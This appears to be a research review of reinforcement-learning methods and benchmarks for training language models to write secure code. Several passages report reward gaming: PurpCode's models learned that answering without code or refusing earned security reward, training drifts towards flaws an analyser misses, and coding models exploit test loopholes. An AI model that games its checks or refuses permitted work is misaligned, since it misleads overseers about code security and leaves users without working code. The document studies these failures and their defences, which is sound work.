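SecCoderX never runs a program during training to see whether it works. Consider a patched lookup that ends like this:

```python
return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (db,)).fetchall()
```

It passes the database connection where it should pass the name, so it fails every time. But it has the same length and the same syntax tree as the correct version, so the two get the same score if the reward model classifies both as secure. The alice test would catch the mistake.

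Keeping close to the earlier answer also preserves any faults in it. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed an average of 60 per cent of the functional tests in CWEval, a benchmark of security-related tasks. Many of the answers that SecCoderX uses for comparison are therefore probably faulty, and a rewrite that fixes one of them can lose points for changing its structure.

The damage in practice was small. After training, the same model passed 56 per cent of CWEval's functional tests, and the 3-billion-parameter version fell from 59 to 57 per cent. CodeLlama-7B improved from 42 to 45 per cent. All three models solved more of the ordinary programming tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ at the first attempt than before. Staying close to the earlier answer seems to prevent the severe losses that other researchers found with SafeCoder and SVEN, but it doesn't preserve function completely.

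### A 10 per cent improvement

Wu and colleagues measure results by the effective safety rate,

(1/*N*) Σ *fᵢ* × *secureᵢ*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *fᵢ* is a program's functional score from 0 to 1, and *secureᵢ* is 1 if the benchmark considers it secure and 0 otherwise. This resembles the functional-and-secure rate but gives partial credit. A secure program that passes half of its tests adds 0.5, whereas the stricter measure would count it as a failure.

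These are averages over CWEval and CyberSecEval:

| Model | Before training | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 13.1% | 19.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 35.8% |

In relative terms, SecCoderX raised the effective safety rate by about 10 per cent, while the earlier methods lowered it by 14 to 54 per cent. SecCoderX's gain was 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points, and the best model still reached only about a third of the maximum score.

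The comparison also measured ProSec's security and function on the same programs, a test ProSec had lacked, and ProSec did badly. Wu and colleagues had to reproduce ProSec for the larger Qwen model using data meant for CodeLlama, which may have put it at a disadvantage with that model. But ProSec also lowered CodeLlama's score.

Unlike REAL's evaluation, this one doesn't use the training reward as the grader, which makes a small gain more credible. The effective safety rate rose by 3.0 to 5.3 points on CyberSecEval, where Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how well each program met the request because the benchmark has no functional tests. On CWEval, which runs tests, the rate rose by 3.9 and 1.4 points for the Qwen models but fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama. CWEval has 119 tasks, so 1.4 points is less than two tasks.

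Wu and colleagues also retrained the larger Qwen model without each part of the reward:

| Reward | Secure | Functional score | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| Complete reward | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
| Without security | 48.1% | 59.7% | 33.2% |
| Without length | 48.3% | 57.1% | 33.5% |
| Without similarity | 56.0% | 50.8% | 36.4% |
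| Without format | 55.4% | 54.6% | 36.4% |

The security term clearly matters, since the share of secure programs barely changes without it. The length term seems just as important, perhaps because it steers the model towards small repairs. Removing the similarity term lowered functionality by 5.6 points but slightly raised the effective safety rate. That measure doesn't count how well insecure programs work, so it can improve while the model becomes less useful.

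In the row without security, the functional score rose by 2.4 points even though that reward does not test whether programs work. That rise may be noise, so the 3.4-point gain in the effective safety rate is encouraging but not conclusive.

### PurpCode: rules first, and a price for refusing

SecCoderX's results fit the idea that models already have much of the knowledge needed for secure coding, and that training needs to reward them for using it. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) instead taught the model secure coding rules explicitly before reinforcement learning. For example, when asked to load a YAML file, the model learns to recall the rule about improper input validation and to choose `yaml.safe_load` over the riskier `yaml.load`. This stage used only training answers that had passed automated checks.

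PurpCode then uses GRPO, with Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru checking whether the code is secure. At first, the models learned that an answer without code always counts as secure. The developers changed the reward for security tasks to 1 for code that passes CodeGuru's checks, 0.8 for refusing to write any, and 0 for vulnerable code. Refusals get some reward because some requests are malicious. But if a model's code has less than an 80 per cent chance of passing, the model would get a higher reward on average by refusing. To discourage this, the training also includes 11,000 ordinary security questions, on which it penalises unnecessary refusals. This seems to have worked, as the final model refused few harmless requests.

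PurpCode uses 46,000 coding tasks to test whether code works, but these are separate from the security tasks. On a security task, a user lookup that always returns an empty list would earn the full reward, because it contains code and CodeGuru would flag nothing in it.

The 32-billion-parameter model did better than other models on two benchmarks that test only security, but worse than some on one that also tests whether the code works. On CyberSecEval, 81 per cent of its programs passed CodeGuru's checks, compared with 72 per cent for the next best model. On CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL, the figures were 95 and 78 per cent. On the Python part of CWEval, however, only 48 per cent of its programs were both functional and secure, compared with 84 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 76 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score to weaker general coding ability and report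 that PurpCode still improved on the model it started from.

PurpCode also weakens one argument for SecCoderX's reward model. Wu and colleagues rejected static analysers partly because these tools are slow. PurpCode reports that much of the delay came from restarting the analyser CodeGuru for every program, and that sending programs in batches made it possible to check thousands in less than a minute. The other objections remain, since an analyser covers a limited set of weaknesses and some analysers need code that compiles.

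### SRCode: rewarding individual tokens

In the lookup function, security depends on a few tokens, but GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. SafeCoder and LPO concentrate their loss on the changed tokens, and Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Their system, SRCode, asks a teacher model to mark the tokens that make a program secure. Each token's reward is

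*r* = *r*₀ + *a* + *g*/*L*.

Here *r*₀ comes from an ordinary reward model, and *a* is a fixed bonus for marked tokens and zero for the rest. If the teacher finds vulnerabilities, *g* is a penalty based on their number and severity, spread over the program's *L* tokens. In the parameterised lookup, the teacher might mark `?` and `(name,)`.

The formula's total bonus grows with the number of marked tokens, so a model might learn to add unnecessary checks. If the bonus were 0.1 per marked token and the penalty −1, a vulnerable program with 15 marked tokens would earn 0.5 from these terms, more than the 0.2 earned by a short, secure program with two.

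The experiments don't show this happening on a harmful scale. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the functional-and-secure rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks changed as follows:

| Training | Functional and secure |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning on finding and repairing vulnerabilities | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning without token rewards | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with token rewards | 38.5% |

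Reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model slightly worse without token rewards, but raised the rate by nearly 8 points with them. The percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, so the gain would be only about four tasks. But the Python tasks showed a similar improvement over the untrained model, from 45 to 54 per cent, and general coding ability did not fall. This is one of the better results for rewards because the test runs the code instead of relying on the teacher's opinion. Still, Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the training depends on the teacher's knowledge of security.

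In the same tests, training on DiSCo, the dataset behind LPO, lowered the functional-and-secure rate on C and C++ from 28.9 to 23.1 per cent. DiSCo draws on Python libraries, so these results don't measure how well LPO works in Python, the language it was made for.

### When every answer gets the same score

GRPO provides no training signal from a group whose answers all score the same. This is a serious problem for vulnerabilities that the model rarely avoids. If a model writes a secure program 15 per cent of the time, a group of ten answers has an 80 per cent chance of containing at least one secure program (1 − 0.85¹⁰). If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the chance is less than 10 per cent.

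*SecureVibe* (2026) rewards a program only if it passes both the functional and the security tests. About 30 per cent of attempts earned the reward on one set of tasks and 15 per cent on another, and the model improved less on the harder set. For unsafe file uploads (CWE-434), no attempt succeeded during training, so the reward had nothing to reinforce.

PurpCode adjusts the size of each batch to make up for requests whose answers all get the same score. If only 40 per cent of the requests in the last batch produced answers with different scores, and the developers want 100 useful requests, the next batch contains 250. This keeps training efficient, but a model that never writes a secure answer still needs to see examples first. When Quan and colleagues left out the fine-tuning stage, the share of SRCode's answers that were both functional and secure fell from 38.5 to 34.6 per cent.

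A security reward is equally uninformative when every program gets full marks. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) weighted functional correctness at 0.6 and security, as measured by Bandit, at 0.4. Because their small model rarely passed a test, they also gave partial credit for code that was valid Python, ran without an error or printed something. They evaluated each version of the model on 20 programming puzzles. Bandit found no problems in any of the programs, so the security score couldn't distinguish one version from another.

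These puzzles mostly require a program to read input and print a result, so they offer few opportunities for the weaknesses Bandit detects. The best version passed at least one test on only one puzzle. Before reinforcement learning, all 20 answers counted as secure, although 11 were not valid Python.

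## When the security score rises and security does not

A security reward pushes a model towards whatever code earns a high score. At first this usually makes the code more secure, because the score is right more often than not. With more training, the score can keep rising while security stops improving or gets worse, which researchers call reward overoptimisation. Developers won't notice this if they grade the model with the same tool that supplied the reward. REAL graded its model this way.

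### How stronger training can undo a gain

Suppose a website needs a user search with an optional field. Half of the reward comes from ordinary tests and half from the simple rule described earlier, which flags SQL only when a program joins strings inside the call to the database. The model writes three versions:

- The parameterised version draws no alert but mishandles the empty field, so it fails one test in five. It earns 0.9.
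- The version that pastes the input inside the call passes every test but draws an alert. It earns 0.5.
- The version that pastes the input a few lines earlier passes every test, and the rule misses it. It earns 1.

By the odds formula for RLHF given earlier, e^(gap/β), the mix of versions changes as the penalty β shrinks and training gets stronger:

| Penalty β | Parameterised | Pasted inside the call | Pasted earlier | Average reward |
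|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 15% | 30% | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 2% | 47% | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0.97 |
| 0.025 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.99 |

As training gets stronger, the share of secure programs nearly doubles and then falls below where it started, while the average reward keeps rising. Moderate training mostly removes the version that scores 0.5. Stronger training then magnifies the small difference between the secure version, which scores 0.9, and the version with a flaw that the rule can't detect, which scores 1, so the flawed version becomes more common.

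Real analysers have gaps like this. In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) present a program written by SVEN that rebuilds an object from data a visitor supplies. Bandit and GPT-4o flag it, but CodeQL reports nothing because it loses track of the data in an error-handling block. They argue that training against analysers teaches models to satisfy patterns instead of reasoning about security. But SVEN never received a reward from CodeQL, so the example shows that the gap exists, not that a model learned to exploit it.

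The first careful measurements of overoptimisation had nothing to do with code security. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

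*R*(*d*) = *d* (*a* − *b* ln *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. By this formula, a model that has moved about 2.7 times as far as the best distance is no better than when it started. A KL penalty didn't raise the peak in these experiments and had much the same effect as stopping early.

The benefit of more feedback data grows slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise that gain by only about 41 per cent. Extra comparisons also don't help an analyser detect a flaw it has no rule for.

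### Four kinds of feedback over five rounds

Something similar can happen without training, when a model keeps revising a program to satisfy a checker. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, from October 2026, tested this before turning to reinforcement learning. It introduces FALCON, which runs a program on hostile inputs and checks the results.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote a program for each of the 119 tasks in CWEval, then revised it over up to five rounds. The researchers ran the experiment four times, each with feedback from a different source:

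- FALCON reported any violation it had observed while the program ran.
- CodeQL reported its warnings.
- A language model read the source code and judged it against a list of security criteria.
- A language model wrote complete security tests, including the output it expected from a secure program.

CWEval's own tests for function and security stayed hidden throughout. The table compares the rise in the share of programs that each source considered secure with the change in the hidden functional-and-secure rate:

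| Source of feedback | Change in its own score | Change in the hidden rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Tests with expected outputs | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the hidden rate rose from 61.3 to 86.6 per cent, or 30 more programs. The loss in the bottom row is only two programs and could easily be chance. But someone who saw only the scores in the middle column would have ranked both language-model methods above CodeQL, although only CodeQL brought an improvement.

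CodeQL's weakness here was poor coverage. In a separate check on CWEval programs, it flagged only 34 per cent of the vulnerable cases. Its score didn't exaggerate the gain, so this part of the experiment isn't evidence of overoptimisation.

The model that read the code had the opposite problem. Its feedback changed many programs, but the gains and losses cancelled out, leaving a net change of zero. Judging by the results for each language, six more Python programs passed the hidden tests by the end, while four fewer passed in C++ and two fewer in Go. False alarms are a likely reason for the losses, because a model that tries to fix a flaw that isn't there can easily break something. When the researchers tested three language models as judges of source code, the models wrongly flagged between 37 and 51 per cent of the secure cases.

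Tests with expected outputs can cause similar damage. If the model that writes a test is wrong about what a secure program should return, a program can pass only by returning the same wrong output.

### Judging what a program did

FALCON asks less of its language models. One model chooses inputs that might expose a flaw but never says what the right result would be. The verdict comes afterwards, from a record of what the program did:

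1. FALCON picks out the functions, methods and classes that the new code has changed.
2. For each one, a language model writes several short test scripts, called probes, that call the code with hostile input or in an unusual environment.
3. FALCON discards any probe that replaces the code under test or carries out the dangerous operation itself, since either could make secure code look vulnerable.
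4. The remaining probes run in a sandbox, which records a trace of inputs, results, errors, side effects and function calls.
5. FALCON checks that the code under test really caused the recorded events, and throws out the evidence if it can't confirm this.
6. A set of fixed rules looks for crashes and for 21 kinds of security violation. If the rules can't decide, a language model may judge the trace.

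For the user lookup, a probe could pass a distinctive string as the name. The trace records what reaches the database. A rule reports SQL injection if the string appears in the text of the command, but not if the program sent it separately as a parameter. The result is the same whether the programmer joined the strings inside the call or ten lines earlier, so the rule closes the gap in the worked example.

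Language models also judge traces better than source code. GPT-5.2 judged 88 per cent of traces correctly, compared with 61 per cent of programs when it read the source code, and judging traces cost about half as much. The fixed rules, which use no model, were 97.5 per cent accurate.

The researchers measured the 97.5 per cent by running CWEval's own tests, whose inputs are designed to expose the flaws. The figure shows that FALCON can usually detect a violation when one occurs, but not whether FALCON's own probes would have triggered it.

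In trials with coding agents, FALCON's checks on the probes rejected 11 per cent of 24,515, mostly because the trace didn't show that the code under test was responsible. Without them, many of those probes could have produced false evidence.

### Training with six rewards

The reinforcement learning experiment used two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and tasks that Yao and colleagues had prepared for REAL. The researchers trained the models with GRPO on 655 tasks and evaluated them on another 164. The reward gave equal weight to the share of functional tests passed and a security score. The six settings differed only in the security score, and the researchers ran each setting three times.

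One security score came from REAL's analyser. Another came from SecCodePRM, a learned model that Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, had built to judge code as someone writes it. SecCodePRM splits a program into steps and gives each one

*r* = *P*(secure) − *P*(vulnerable),

a number between −1 and 1. When it combines the steps into one score, it gives the riskiest most of the weight. Its training data included pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, with the changed steps in the vulnerable version marked as bad.

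SecCodePRM had looked strong in its developers' tests. It classified 96.8 per cent of functions correctly on PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable functions and their fixes, but only 72 per cent on SVEN's pairs. It also raised the functional-and-secure rate on CWEval by 13 points when it was used to help choose the best of 20 answers. Its developers suggested using it as a reward for reinforcement learning but didn't try it.

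In all six settings, the training reward rose steadily. The hidden tests gave very different results:

| Security score used in training | Functional and secure, 3 billion parameters | Functional and secure, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
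| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

When REAL's analyser or SecCodePRM alone supplied the reward, much less of the rise in reward carried over to the hidden tests. In the smaller model, the rate on the hidden tests eventually fell while the reward kept rising, as in the worked example and the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. This is the clearest evidence so far of overoptimisation in training for secure code. But the reported rate combines function and security, so the fall could come from more vulnerable programs, more broken ones, or both.

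SecCodePRM's poor result doesn't necessarily contradict its good one on CWEval. Choosing among 20 answers applies only mild optimization pressure, because the model still writes the same answers. Fifty passes of reinforcement learning can move the model towards code unlike any that SecCodePRM's developers labeled.

Combining the two weaker scores brought no improvement over REAL's analyser alone, but adding FALCON to either one helped a lot. The worked example suggests why. If the security half of the reward averages the simple rule with a probe that detects both kinds of pasting, the reward for the hidden paste drops from 1 to 0.75, while the parameterised version stays at 0.9. Stronger training then consistently favours the secure version. A second analyser that also missed the hidden paste would leave its reward at 1.

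All the combinations were plain averages, so a program could still earn half of the security reward by satisfying only one of the two scorers. Earlier work on reward models found that more cautious combinations can reduce overoptimisation. One such rule, taking the lower of the two scores, might have worked better than averaging for REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM.

The gaps between FALCON and the two weaker scores are large enough to take seriously. At 7 billion parameters, FALCON leads REAL's analyser by about 19 of the 164 tasks. The extra 2.2 points from adding the analyser amount to fewer than four tasks, so that difference could be noise.

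### The grader also runs the code

FALCON chose a grader that, like its reward, runs programs and looks for bad behaviour. In the comparison described earlier, Yao and colleagues graded the same set of tasks with their analyser and reached the opposite ranking. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 62 per cent for function and security together after training on the analyser, and 32 per cent after training on security tests.

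The hidden tests are the better grader of the two. They are separate from the probes used in training, and a program that fails one has actually done something wrong. But a flaw that neither the probes nor the hidden tests trigger would go undetected during both training and evaluation, so FALCON may look somewhat better than it is.

Running code doesn't make a reward good by itself, either. Yao and colleagues' model also passed fewer functional tests when the reward came from their security tests than when it came from their analyser, and this result doesn't depend on how security is graded. The FALCON paper does not include those tests as a seventh setting, so it is unclear how much of FALCON's advantage comes from running the code and how much from its particular probes and rules.

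### Why an uncertain program gets full marks

In the repair experiment, a language model judged the cases that the fixed rules could not decide. FALCON leaves this model out of the reinforcement learning reward, which gives a program a security score of 0 only if a probe makes it crash or triggers one of the rules, and 1 otherwise. A program therefore counts as secure even if its trace is unclear or no valid probe tested it.

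Programs whose security is uncertain get full security reward because a false alarm does more harm in training than in a single review. If a rule wrongly flagged a sound way of opening a file, the model would lose reward every time it used that method, and would learn to avoid it or surround it with needless checks. Giving uncertain programs full reward means that the model loses security reward only after something observable has gone wrong.

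A vulnerable program gets the same reward as a secure one if the security probes miss its flaws. The functional tests discourage useless programs, but they can't detect these flaws either.

Reusing the same probes makes this worse. To save time, the developers had a small model, Qwen3-8B, read answers from the original model and write each task's probes once, then used those probes to test every later answer to that task. A flaw that the probes don't reach therefore goes undetected every time, and the model being trained could learn to write code that resists these probes and little else. The developers acknowledge this risk and propose writing new probes during training.

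Other work on coding agents suggests that FALCON's probes should be repaired during training. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, found that some loopholes in tests appear only as a model improves, so repairing the tests before training isn't enough. Repairing them during training cut the rate at which models earned credit by exploiting a loophole from 36.9 to 0.06 per cent, and raised the share of new tasks solved within eight attempts from 21.7 to 46.7 per cent. These were ordinary programming tasks, not security ones, but FALCON's probes are also tests and may develop loopholes in the same way.

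Developers also have to protect the system that runs the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each submission in a separate environment, so a model can't carry over changes that affect its grade. The developers removed project history that could reveal the answer and had another model inspect passing submissions for signs of cheating.

### How far the result reaches

The reinforcement learning result comes from two small models. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model overoptimised about as much as a smaller one, so size alone may not prevent overoptimisation. But in the FALCON experiment, the hidden rate clearly fell only in the smaller model. Nobody has published the same comparison for a model near the current frontier.

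The repair method does work with stronger models. On SecCodeBench-V2, a benchmark based mostly on real vulnerabilities, it raised the functional-and-secure rate of three GPT-5.4 models by 22.5 to 24 points. Even with repair, the strongest of them reached only 31 per cent on the Go tasks. Repair doesn't change the model itself, so these gains are weak evidence of what training on FALCON's verdicts would do at that scale.

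FALCON's fixed rules cover 33 CWE categories, all known types of weakness. Some rules need information that only the task can supply. The rule for missing authorisation, for example, works only if the task makes clear who should not have access. On the OpenEMR task described earlier, where the permission appears only in code for another page, FALCON would have the same difficulty as any other judge.

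An attack also has to be found before it can count. In one test, language models wrote probes for programs by GPT-5.4, and the researchers measured the share of tasks in which FALCON reported a violation:

| Probes requested per task | Written by GPT-5.4 | Written by GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 2–5 | 27% | 14% |
| 5–10 | 36% | 17% |
| 10–20 | 40% | 17% |

The stronger model was still finding more flaws at the largest budget, so a program that passes five probes may well fail the fifteenth. The weaker model soon stopped finding new ones. Qwen3-8B, which wrote the probes for the training experiment, is smaller than either model, and its probes probably missed many flaws. It is encouraging that FALCON did so well with these probes, and better ones might improve its results further.

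Running code also takes more time and computing power than scanning it. Each answer needs a working environment, and each probe needs its own process. The training experiment kept this manageable by using short programs and a fixed set of probes. For changes to a large project, building and testing may take longer than writing the code.

### An attacker that keeps learning

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also bases its rewards on running code, but it trains a model to review code rather than write it. One group of models edits isolated copies of real applications, sometimes hiding a known type of weakness in an otherwise useful change. Another group reviews the changes. The editing models get no reward unless the change builds, passes its tests and completes its task. An existing exploit test must also succeed if the change is meant to be vulnerable, and fail if it is meant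 to be clean.

The system can therefore identify exploitable changes without relying on a static verdict. In a check of 600 changes, static verdicts flagged 18.3 per cent of the changes that the exploit tests could not trigger and missed 4.6 per cent of the changes that the tests could trigger. That miss rate is far lower than CodeQL's on CWEval, perhaps because the researchers already knew which few weaknesses to look for.

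Testing the reviewer only on the application used in training would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on unfamiliar code. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on vulnerable and on clean changes) was 87.0 per cent on the training application but 64.8 per cent on four unfamiliar applications, where guessing would give 50. On the same four, ordinary fine-tuning on security data gave 59.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 without further training reached 60.4 per cent.

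The most useful result for FALCON is that the reviewer did worse when its opponents, the editing models, stopped learning. It reached only 60.8 per cent on unfamiliar applications and lost most of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. Pahwa and colleagues point out that a reviewer's training reward keeps rising if its opponent stalls, so the reward can't show whether the reviewer is improving. FALCON's probes are fixed, so they don't learn either. A writer may respond differently from a reviewer, but the result is a good reason to test FALCON with probes that change during training.

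Running the exploit tests, rather than updating the models, limited how fast training could go, so Pahwa and colleagues trained on each batch of results four times to get more use from it.

The reviewer would also raise many false alarms. On the familiar application, it could detect 84 per cent of vulnerable changes while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of clean ones. If 1 change in 100 is vulnerable, only about 8 per cent of the warnings would be correct. And each exploit test confirms just one type of weakness, chosen before training begins. The editing models get no reward for a flaw that needs several steps to exploit, or that builds up over several commits, so the reviewer never trains on it.

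## Whether released models have become more secure

Outsiders mostly can't see the training data and feedback AI companies use, but they can test whether the finished models write more secure code. The average security of short, isolated functions has hardly changed since 2025. Coding agents, which edit whole projects, improved clearly during 2026, although about half of their attempts on one demanding benchmark still produced code that worked but had a vulnerability.

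### Eighty functions and more than a hundred models

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has given the same 80 tasks to more than 100 models. Each task shows the model one function with some code missing and a comment describing what the missing code should do (Veracode, *GenAI Code Security Report*, 2025). For example, one comment asks for all the columns of a user table where the ID matches. The prompt never mentions security. Veracode wrote five tasks for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, outdated encryption methods, and log injection, where an attacker's input forges entries in a program's log. Veracode's own static analyser then checks the finished function for the weakness that the task tests for.

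In the first report, from July 2025, models avoided the weakness in 55 per cent of tasks. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives an average of 56 per cent a year later. Of the 11 models in the latest set, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68 per cent, and six scored between 50 and 53 per cent. Almost all the code now compiles, up from about half in 2023.

The first report and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) also give the average for each weakness:

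| Weakness | Avoided, 2025 report | Avoided, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated encryption | 86% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% |

This split probably explains why so many models score about 50 per cent. Each weakness accounts for a quarter of the tasks, so a model that always avoids the first two and never avoids the others scores exactly 50 per cent.

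The first two weaknesses have a fix that is correct whatever the rest of the program does. For the other two, the correct fix depends on which variables contain text from outsiders, and Veracode acknowledges that a model can't determine this from a single function. Half of the test therefore measures whether a model cleans up data by default, rather than whether it detects a danger visible in the code.

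The one-point rise in the headline figure means very little. The four averages for 2026 have a mean of 49 per cent, not 56, and the published averages for small, medium and large models are also all below 56. Veracode may have calculated these averages over different sets of models.

Veracode checks that the code compiles, but not that it works. A model could pass by leaving out the database query, but a manual check of a small sample suggested that this is extremely rare. Veracode also chose weaknesses that its analyser detects accurately, and left out path traversal because the right check depends on the application. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that the company has an obvious interest in alarming results. That is more a reason to distrust the choice of tasks than the comparison between models, because all the models were tested on the same tasks with the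 same analyser.

### GPT-5 and the guesses about its training

The GPT-5 models that reason before answering did stand out. In October 2025, Veracode reported scores of 72 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 70 per cent for GPT-5, while most models of the time scored between 50 and 59 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50 per cent. GPT-5-chat, which does not reason before answering, scored 52 per cent.

A score of 70 per cent is 56 tasks out of 80. Even if GPT-5 passed all 40 tasks on SQL injection and outdated encryption, it must also have passed at least 16 of the 40 on cross-site scripting and log injection (assuming all its code compiled). That is 40 per cent, about three times the average for those two flaws. GPT-5 evidently cleaned up data far more often than other models, but the test can't show whether the cleaning was necessary or damaged the output.

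Veracode offers two explanations, both of them guesses. The first is that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on security tasks, since its model card reports results from contests in which models hack into software. But a company can also run such contests to find out how dangerous a model is, so a published score is not evidence of training. The second is that OpenAI may have tuned the model's reasoning with secure code or with examples of good reasoning about security, which would fit the low score of GPT-5-chat.

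The results for the next models make both explanations harder to accept. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were no better than GPT-4.1, within the margin of error. If OpenAI had found a training method that reliably made code more secure, it would presumably have kept using it, though different reasoning settings could also explain the drop. Reasoning in general seems to help only a little, since reasoning models averaged 56 per cent in the 2026 results and other models averaged 51 per cent.

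The Next Web calls GPT-5.5's score of 68 per cent a step backwards from the earlier record of 72 per cent, but on 80 tasks the difference is about three functions.

Veracode attributes the flat average to models continuing to learn from much the same public code. Java scores only 30 per cent, and Veracode suspects the reason is that a lot of public Java code was written before programmers recognised SQL injection. Both ideas fit the way pretraining works. But in its October update, Veracode also suggests that newer models avoid SQL injection more often because modern training data contains fewer such flaws, which is hard to reconcile with its explanation that the data has barely changed. Veracode tested none of these explanations.

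### Agents that rebuild a missing feature

Programmers increasingly use coding agents. An agent combines a model with software, called a harness, that lets the model read a project's files, run commands and test its changes. An agent can therefore find information that a single function doesn't show, such as where a value comes from.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks for such agents. Each task comes from an open-source Python project in which a programmer wrote a feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The researchers went back to the vulnerable version, removed the feature, and had a model write a request for it that doesn't mention the vulnerability. The agent has to rebuild the feature, which takes 175 lines on average. The project's older tests check whether the feature works, and tests that came with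 the fix, which the agent never sees, check whether the vulnerability is back.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and that the fixed version passed both. They also read every security test and rewrote those that would have rejected a different but equally secure solution.

One task comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The agent has to write the function that compares a password with the stored one. If there is no usable password to compare, Django's secure version runs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. Claude Sonnet 4's version returned an answer immediately in that case. It worked, but an attacker who timed the responses could learn which usernames exist.

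Claude Sonnet 4, in a harness called SWE-agent, produced working code in 57.0 per cent of the tasks, but code that was also secure in only 11.8 per cent. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* reports that a newer model, GPT-5.4, in a harness called OpenCode, produced working code in 93.01 per cent of the tasks (173) and code that was also secure in 28.49 per cent (53). The benchmark's criteria allow a few failed tests in some tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 68.8 and 20.3 per cent over three harnesses, so OpenCode seems to have suited it unusually well.

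These rates don't apply to everyday programming, because every task comes from code in which a human programmer made a security mistake. They are more useful for comparing models over time.

### The improvement in 2026

Endor Labs, which also sells security software, has been running SusVibes on commercial agents since February 2026. It uses an earlier version with 200 tasks, leaves a few overly strict ones out of the scores, and asks the agents to follow good security practice. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the company first repeated some of the original tests and got similar results.

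The table combines scores from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with scores from two later tests, described in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Model | Harness | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% |
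| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 63.1% | 21.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |

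The share of working code that was secure rose from 13 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 43 per cent for Fable 5.1. Better general programming alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Opus 4.6 wrote working code far more often than Sonnet 4, but its secure share was still about 14 per cent.

The last column is less encouraging. With either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, a developer who accepted any code that passed the functional tests would have ended up with a vulnerability in about half of the tasks. Astra completed many more tasks securely, but the share of tasks with working but insecure code didn't fall.

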